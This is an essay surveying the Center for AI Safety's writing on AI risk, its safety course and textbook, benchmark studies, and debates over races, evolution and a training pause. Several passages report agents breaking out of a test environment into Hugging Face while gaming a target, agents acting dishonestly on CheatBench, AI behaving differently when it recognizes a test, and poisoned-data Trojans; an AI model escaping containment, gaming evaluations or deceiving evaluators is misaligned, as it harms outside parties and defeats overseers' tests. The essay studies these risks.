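This incident is much stronger evidence than a boat going in circles. Agents broke out of a test environment and into an outside company, at least partly because they were gaming a target. The incident was also an organizational accident, since OpenAI had lowered the safeguards and the test environment's isolation failed. It does not confirm the treacherous turn, which requires an AI to hide a lasting goal of its own until it is strong enough to act.

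### When one risk feeds another

The break-in fits two of the categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected such overlaps. In one of their examples, an AI race leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. In another, a hurried research team mistakes general progress in AI for progress in safety. Its work speeds up the race and leaves less time to learn how to control the next model.

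These chains are hypothetical, though each link is plausible. They also explain why the layers in the Swiss cheese model are unlikely to fail independently, since competition can weaken many of them at once.

### The evolutionary argument

The race chapter also contains a more ambitious argument, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, set out at length. Natural selection does not need genes. It occurs wherever three conditions hold:

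- **Variation:** Individuals differ. Developers build many AI systems with different abilities and goals.
- **Retention:** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers build on successful models and imitate their rivals'.
- **Differential fitness:** Some variants spread faster than others. Customers and companies adopt some AIs widely and drop the rest.

Hendrycks concludes that selection will favor selfish AIs. By "selfish" he means behavior that spreads an AI's own traits at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law," so it will tend to earn more, and companies will copy it.

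Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures whether variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how much copies differ from their originals.

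Suppose half of all AIs are deceptive, and each deceptive AI leaves three exact copies while each honest one leaves two. The deceptive share rises from 50 to 60 percent in one generation. If customers detect deception, so that deceptive AIs leave two copies and honest ones leave three, the share falls to 40 percent. So the three conditions guarantee that selection can occur, but not that it favors selfishness.

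Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute this step of the argument. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for Darwinian evolution but think it is a marginal case. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps, borrow features from competitors, and choose changes with some idea of their effects. Boudry and Friederich think a better comparison is domestication, in which a breeder decides which animals reproduce. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people have bred to be friendly and obedient. Even fierce competition between breeders need not produce vicious dogs if buyers want gentle ones.

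*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the reply, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, and that people should not fear that AIs will want to enslave or exterminate them.

Today's AI industry is more like domestication than wild evolution, because people still choose which models to train and sell. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Hendrycks had already noted that an AI may spread by merely *appearing* useful, and the CheatBench results show that agents will act dishonestly to earn approval. A developer who rewards high scores may therefore get models that are good at scoring well, whether or not they are useful.

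Boudry and Friederich also agree that superintelligent AIs that "go feral," reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. They set aside the separate argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power, so refuting the evolutionary argument would not refute the coffee example. Boudry later wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the power-seeking argument rests on "contested assumptions."

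### Gradual collapse and normal technology

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI by how they unfold. A *decisive* risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, until society is too fragile to survive a shock.

The Overview describes both a decisive catastrophe, in its bioterrorism story, and an accumulative one, in its account of growing dependence on AI. But sorting risks by cause works less well for a slow collapse, which may have dozens of causes and no culprit. Some of the remedies also suit a slow collapse badly. An off-switch is useful against a sudden takeover, but after years of growing dependence, people may no longer be willing to use it.

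Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly even when inventions come quickly. They think this gives people time to regulate each use and keep control. They doubt that races inevitably reward recklessness, and point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo prospered while its more aggressive rival, Cruise, shut down after a safety failure. They would put most effort into resilience, such as better cybersecurity, and oppose restricting AI to a few organizations.

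This seriously challenges the race chapter's account of companies handing over control because they must. It is less reassuring about rogue AIs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do harm before society had adopted them, because a developer's own test gave them enough access. Still, Hugging Face used AI to fight back, as its chief executive, Clem Delangue, explained at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 (Constantin). Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience.

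### From safety rules to a pause

CAIS's remedies have become more forceful since 2023. Most of the Overview's proposals relied on regulators, careful companies and cooperation between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) assumed much less trust. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and possibly later with strikes on data centers. Fear of sabotage should deter countries from making such a bid. The plan also included keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and strengthening the American chip industry.

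The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Analysts at RAND questioned the comparison because a missile launch is visible, whereas a country might not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. Under MAIM, the country would also have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, and might cause the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the plan needed clearer and earlier red lines. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in an article titled *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The title is consistent with deterrence being dangerous, as long as the alternatives are worse.

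On the DealBook panel in November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause, which he described as "a more blunt intervention." Under his proposal, Constantin reports, companies could still sell access to existing models. They would spend the pause making those models more reliable and secure and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The proposal is close to the position Hendrycks and colleagues held in 2023. They already wanted years of testing between generations of AI, and thought rapid development was imprudent until the existential risk was negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. But they proposed rules that might slow companies down, whereas this proposal would order them to stop.

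Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." But the Overview argues that the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialized chips, which few organizations can afford and which governments could track much as they track uranium.

That answer is convincing for the largest projects, which are hard to hide, but it becomes less convincing as AI becomes more efficient. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer chips, inspectors will have to watch more data centers, including smaller ones. Hendrycks's exception for selling existing models also makes inspection harder. The same chips can run an old model or train a new one, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

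## What do the course and the textbook teach?

CAIS's course, *Intro to ML Safety* (2022), and its textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), both borrow heavily from safety engineering, the discipline of preventing accidents in systems such as aircraft and power plants. The course requires a solid background in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The textbook is for readers without that background and covers accidents, markets and arms races as well as AI models.

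### Intro to ML Safety

Most earlier teaching material on AI safety was written for readers who already took the risk of extinction seriously. Hendrycks spent eight months developing a course for machine learning researchers who might not share that concern. CAIS ran it online over eight weeks, with recorded lectures, readings, written assignments and a weekly discussion, and offered eligible students $500 for completing it. Students also write code, for instance to detect inputs that differ from a model's training data.

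The course begins with accident models from engineering, including the Swiss cheese model, and then turns to four areas of research. *Robustness* means withstanding hazards. An attacker can make a classifier misidentify an image by altering it very slightly, so students program defenses against such attacks. *Monitoring* means identifying hazards. A model trained on poisoned data can behave normally until its input contains a secret trigger, and students try to detect these "Trojans" before anyone sets them off.

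In the course, *alignment* means reducing hazards within the model, such as wrong goals. One lecture distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A model that repeats a popular myth because its internal representations contain the myth is honest but not truthful. *Systemic safety* means reducing hazards around the model. For example, better cyberdefense makes it harder for a reckless group to steal a careful developer's system.

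An engineer from the oil and gas industry, who had never worked in machine learning, took the course soon after its release and reviewed it in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The engineer praised the use of real accident models and the idea of several imperfect barriers, but thought the four areas seemed to overlap, and asked why a model whose goals hold up in new situations is an example of robustness and not alignment. Many techniques came from image classification, and the engineer doubted that they would help with much more powerful systems. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create the course, partly agreed but thought the techniques could still offer insight.

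The review's most serious complaint was that the lectures on existential risk described few concrete ways a disaster could happen and relied on the opinions of famous people. Woodside replied that this part was unfinished. A reader suggested another reason for restraint, saying that long arguments about extinction might put off researchers who came for the technical content. Such restraint would suit the course's purpose, but it leaves skeptics without the argument they most need to examine.

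### Safety without extra capability

One lecture teaches that researchers should not make models safer only by making them more capable, a rule CAIS applies to its own research. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method for safety, but it also made language models better at many tasks. Hendrycks wants researchers to measure both effects and choose work that improves safety more than capability.

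The engineer doubted that the course followed its own rule, because a classifier that resists attacks looks like a better classifier. Woodside answered that robust models tend to be less accurate.

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 CAIS paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues, tested this kind of question with data. The researchers gave 26 chat models ordinary capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capabilities score. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relationship, and minus 100 percent means the reverse order.

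| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resists a computer-generated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
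| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could engage in what the researchers call "safetywashing" by training a bigger model and advertising its higher scores on those benchmarks as progress on safety.

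Their results on image models partly support both the engineer and Woodside. Resistance to deliberate pixel attacks correlated at −41.8 percent with ordinary accuracy, as Woodside would expect. But accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, correlated at 97.9 percent with ordinary accuracy. Language models showed a similar split between jailbreaks and older tests of tricky wording, which suggests that lessons from image classifiers can carry over. The study did not test Trojan detection or anomaly detection, so it leaves much of the course's monitoring material unexamined.

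How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what they test. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, because their confidence matches their accuracy. But on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first gets 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) and the second gets 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that removes this effect.

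A researcher could still use a capability-linked benchmark fairly by comparing two safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that developers ignore such conventions. They point to Google DeepMind, which reported its score on a set of bias questions as a safety result, although the test's creators had included those questions only for comparison.

The paper's broader conclusion, that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research, goes beyond the data. Alignment theory could still be right even though MT-Bench is a poor measure of alignment. The sycophancy result even supports a central worry of alignment theorists, that greater ability does not by itself bring better behavior. The weaker correlations are also uncertain, because with only 26 models, a correlation of around 30 percent could easily arise by chance.

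Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found further problems with safety benchmarks when they compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Scores on BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models, matched scores on reasoning tests more closely than they matched scores on other bias tests.

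*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in recordings of agents. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Scores on that measure correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.76, where 1 is perfect), but the share of harmless recordings that a model correctly cleared had almost no correlation with it (0.16). Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best of 18 models at not completing harmful tasks and worst at clearing harmless recordings. Whether a benchmark measures safety therefore depends partly on which of its scores is used.

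### The textbook

Hendrycks argues that most people think about AI risk using assumptions they have never spelled out. He wants to replace those assumptions with explicit models that have proved useful in other fields, and no single discipline has enough of these models.

The part called "AI and Societal-Scale Risks" contains an informal version of the Overview and an introduction to how AI works. "Safety" has chapters on individual AI systems, safety engineering and complex systems. "Ethics and Society" covers what AI should aim at, why groups fail to cooperate, and governance. The Overview's four categories of risk correspond loosely to later chapters. For example, the safety engineering chapter develops the material on organizational accidents.

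Engineers know how to keep one broken component from causing a disaster, economists can explain why companies harm people who are not their customers, and philosophers ask what an obedient AI should do when its users disagree about right and wrong. Hendrycks considers a "moral parliament," in which simulated representatives of different moral theories negotiate and vote. He links this to the engineering principle of redundancy, since the other representatives could outvote one whose theory gives a terrible answer in an unusual case.

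The book also takes positions, tentatively favoring AI that promotes wellbeing with extra weight on people who are worse off. Hendrycks gives little space to several present harms, including misinformation and loss of privacy, because other authors already cover them well. Critics who think extinction gets too much attention will see this choice as another example, though the book does have a substantial section on bias and fairness.

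### Calculating risk

The safety engineering chapter starts with a simple equation:

Risk = probability × severity

A volcano that is likely to erupt poses little risk if nobody lives nearby. Hendrycks then adds two factors:

Risk = probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability

He explains them with the example of a wet floor. Exposure depends on how many people cross it, and probability is the chance that someone crossing it will slip. Severity depends on how hard the floor is, and vulnerability on how easily that person's bones break.

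Suppose a company's AI agent has a 1 percent chance of deleting important files on each task. A deletion would cost $10,000 without backups, the company runs 200 tasks a month, and its backups prevent half the loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000 × 200 × 0.5, or $10,000 a month. If better backups prevent 90 percent of the loss, the figure falls to $2,000 without any change to the AI.

The course uses a similar equation to organize research. Robustness is supposed to reduce vulnerability, monitoring to reduce exposure, and alignment to reduce the hazard itself. The engineer objected that exposure means coming into contact with a hazard, while monitoring means revealing a hidden one. The textbook keeps the link between monitoring and exposure on the grounds that monitoring helps people avoid hazards, which is plausible only if someone acts on the warning.

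Hendrycks describes probability using "nines of reliability." A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. If p is the reliability as a decimal, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p). Used once a day, these systems fail on average once every 10, 100 and 1,000 days, respectively. Each extra nine makes the average time between failures ten times as long, though going from 99 to 99.9 percent sounds like a small improvement.

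These figures are averages, so a system with two nines has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in its first 100 uses. Even with three nines of reliability, an AI that makes a million decisions a day gets about 1,000 of them wrong every day. Hendrycks also points out that nines measure only how often a system fails, not how serious the failures are, and a mistake by a self-driving car matters more than one by a game-playing program.

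Establishing a high number of nines takes a lot of testing. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it has at least three nines. This assumes that the tests resemble real use, so the calculation may be little help with an AI that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, or with a kind of disaster that has never happened. Hendrycks replies that people can still reduce exposure or vulnerability when they cannot estimate the probability. This helps them find precautions but not decide how much to spend on each.

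Hendrycks suggests dividing the risk by people's ability to cope, which makes it enormous or infinite when a failure is irreversible. But if two dangers both have infinite risk, the equation cannot show which deserves more attention. It also treats a tiny chance of extinction like a large one.

Nines are more useful here because they still distinguish between probabilities. Hendrycks suggests aiming for less than a 0.01 percent chance of existential catastrophe per century. If the risk stayed constant at that level, the average wait for a catastrophe would be 10,000 centuries, or a million years. The Overview's example of a negligible risk, 0.001 percent, is ten times lower, so the average wait would be ten million years. No one knows how to measure either figure for an AI system.

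### Why companies might cut safety

The textbook introduces game theory through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. The same structure can apply to two AI companies. The table below shows hypothetical profits in millions of dollars, with Company A's first.

| | B keeps its safety work | B cuts its safety work |
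|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safety work** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A cuts its safety work** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps its safety work, A can raise its profit from 6 to 8 by cutting its own. If B cuts, A can raise its profit from 0 to 4 by cutting too. B faces the same choice, so both cut and earn 4, although both could have earned 6 by keeping their safety work.

A regulator could change the result with a fine. With a fine of 3, a company that cut its safety work while its rival did not would earn 5, so it would rather keep the work if it expected its rival to do the same. If it expected the rival to cut, it would still cut too, since it would earn 1 instead of 0. A fine above 4 would make keeping the safety work the better choice whatever the rival did. Hendrycks shows the same effect with prisoners, where a moderate punishment for confessing makes silence stable without ruling out mutual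 betrayal.

Companies also meet repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that cuts corners. In computer tournaments of the repeated game, a strategy called tit-for-tat often won by cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. But cooperation can break down if both players know which round is last, because neither can punish a betrayal in that round. An AI race could have the same weakness if companies believe the first to build superintelligence will win for good.

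The table leaves out the public, who may suffer most from an accident. It also assumes that the companies know their payoffs. Suppose each company that cuts safety adds a small chance of a disaster that would cost both companies $1 billion. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the expected cost is $1 million to each company, and cutting safety is still more profitable. If it is 1 percent, the expected cost is $10 million, and each company does better by keeping its safety work, whatever its rival does. So companies that disagree about the probability may also disagree about which game they are playing. If the disaster is irreversible, they also cannot learn from it in a later round.

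Hendrycks also presents a more alarming model, in which two companies compete by accepting ever more risk. Under its assumptions, each accepts up to a 33 percent chance of a loss as large as the prize. He suggests that if companies value winning almost as much as survival, they might accept a 33 percent chance of existential catastrophe. He calls this a toy model, and the 33 percent figure is not a forecast. That last suggestion treats a company's survival as comparable to humanity's, and executives who expected to die in the catastrophe would have strong reasons not to treat the two as comparable.

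### Readers and students

The textbook was available free online by May 2024. CRC Press, an imprint of Taylor & Francis, publishes the print edition, dated 2025. The open-access license lets people share the book for noncommercial purposes but not distribute altered versions. There is also an audiobook, and CAIS offers lecture slides for teachers.

CAIS also teaches the book through a free online course. CAIS's 2024 launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, describes nine weeks of small-group discussions followed by a four-week personal project. The course had taught more than 500 students by June 2025, according to *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025). In 2026, CAIS advertises it with the words "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders." These student numbers come from CAIS and don't measure how much students learned or whether they went on to work in AI safety. A separate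 introductory course on Coursera covers what drives AI development, the main risks and governance.

The printed book opens with endorsements from Bengio, Krueger and the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak. Bengio had signed the Statement on AI Risk and Krueger had proposed its one-sentence form, so their support is unsurprising. Barak recommends the book "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments." Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and these give no evidence of how well the book works in a classroom.

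### What has aged since 2024

The chapters on safety engineering and collective action have aged least because their main tools do not depend on any particular AI model. The chapter on individual AI systems mainly needs newer examples. It warns that AI systems may learn to deceive their evaluators, and teachers can now use the CheatBench results and the Hugging Face break-in to discuss how agents game their tests. The older course could also use the break-in as an example. The engineer had complained that the course taught a method for investigating complex accidents but never applied it, probably because machine learning had not yet had a large enough accident.

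The introduction to AI and the governance chapter are the most dated, because the technology and the politics have changed so much. The governance chapter predates Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Hendrycks's call for a pause. It is useful as an account of the options in 2024, but not as a guide to what Hendrycks now recommends.
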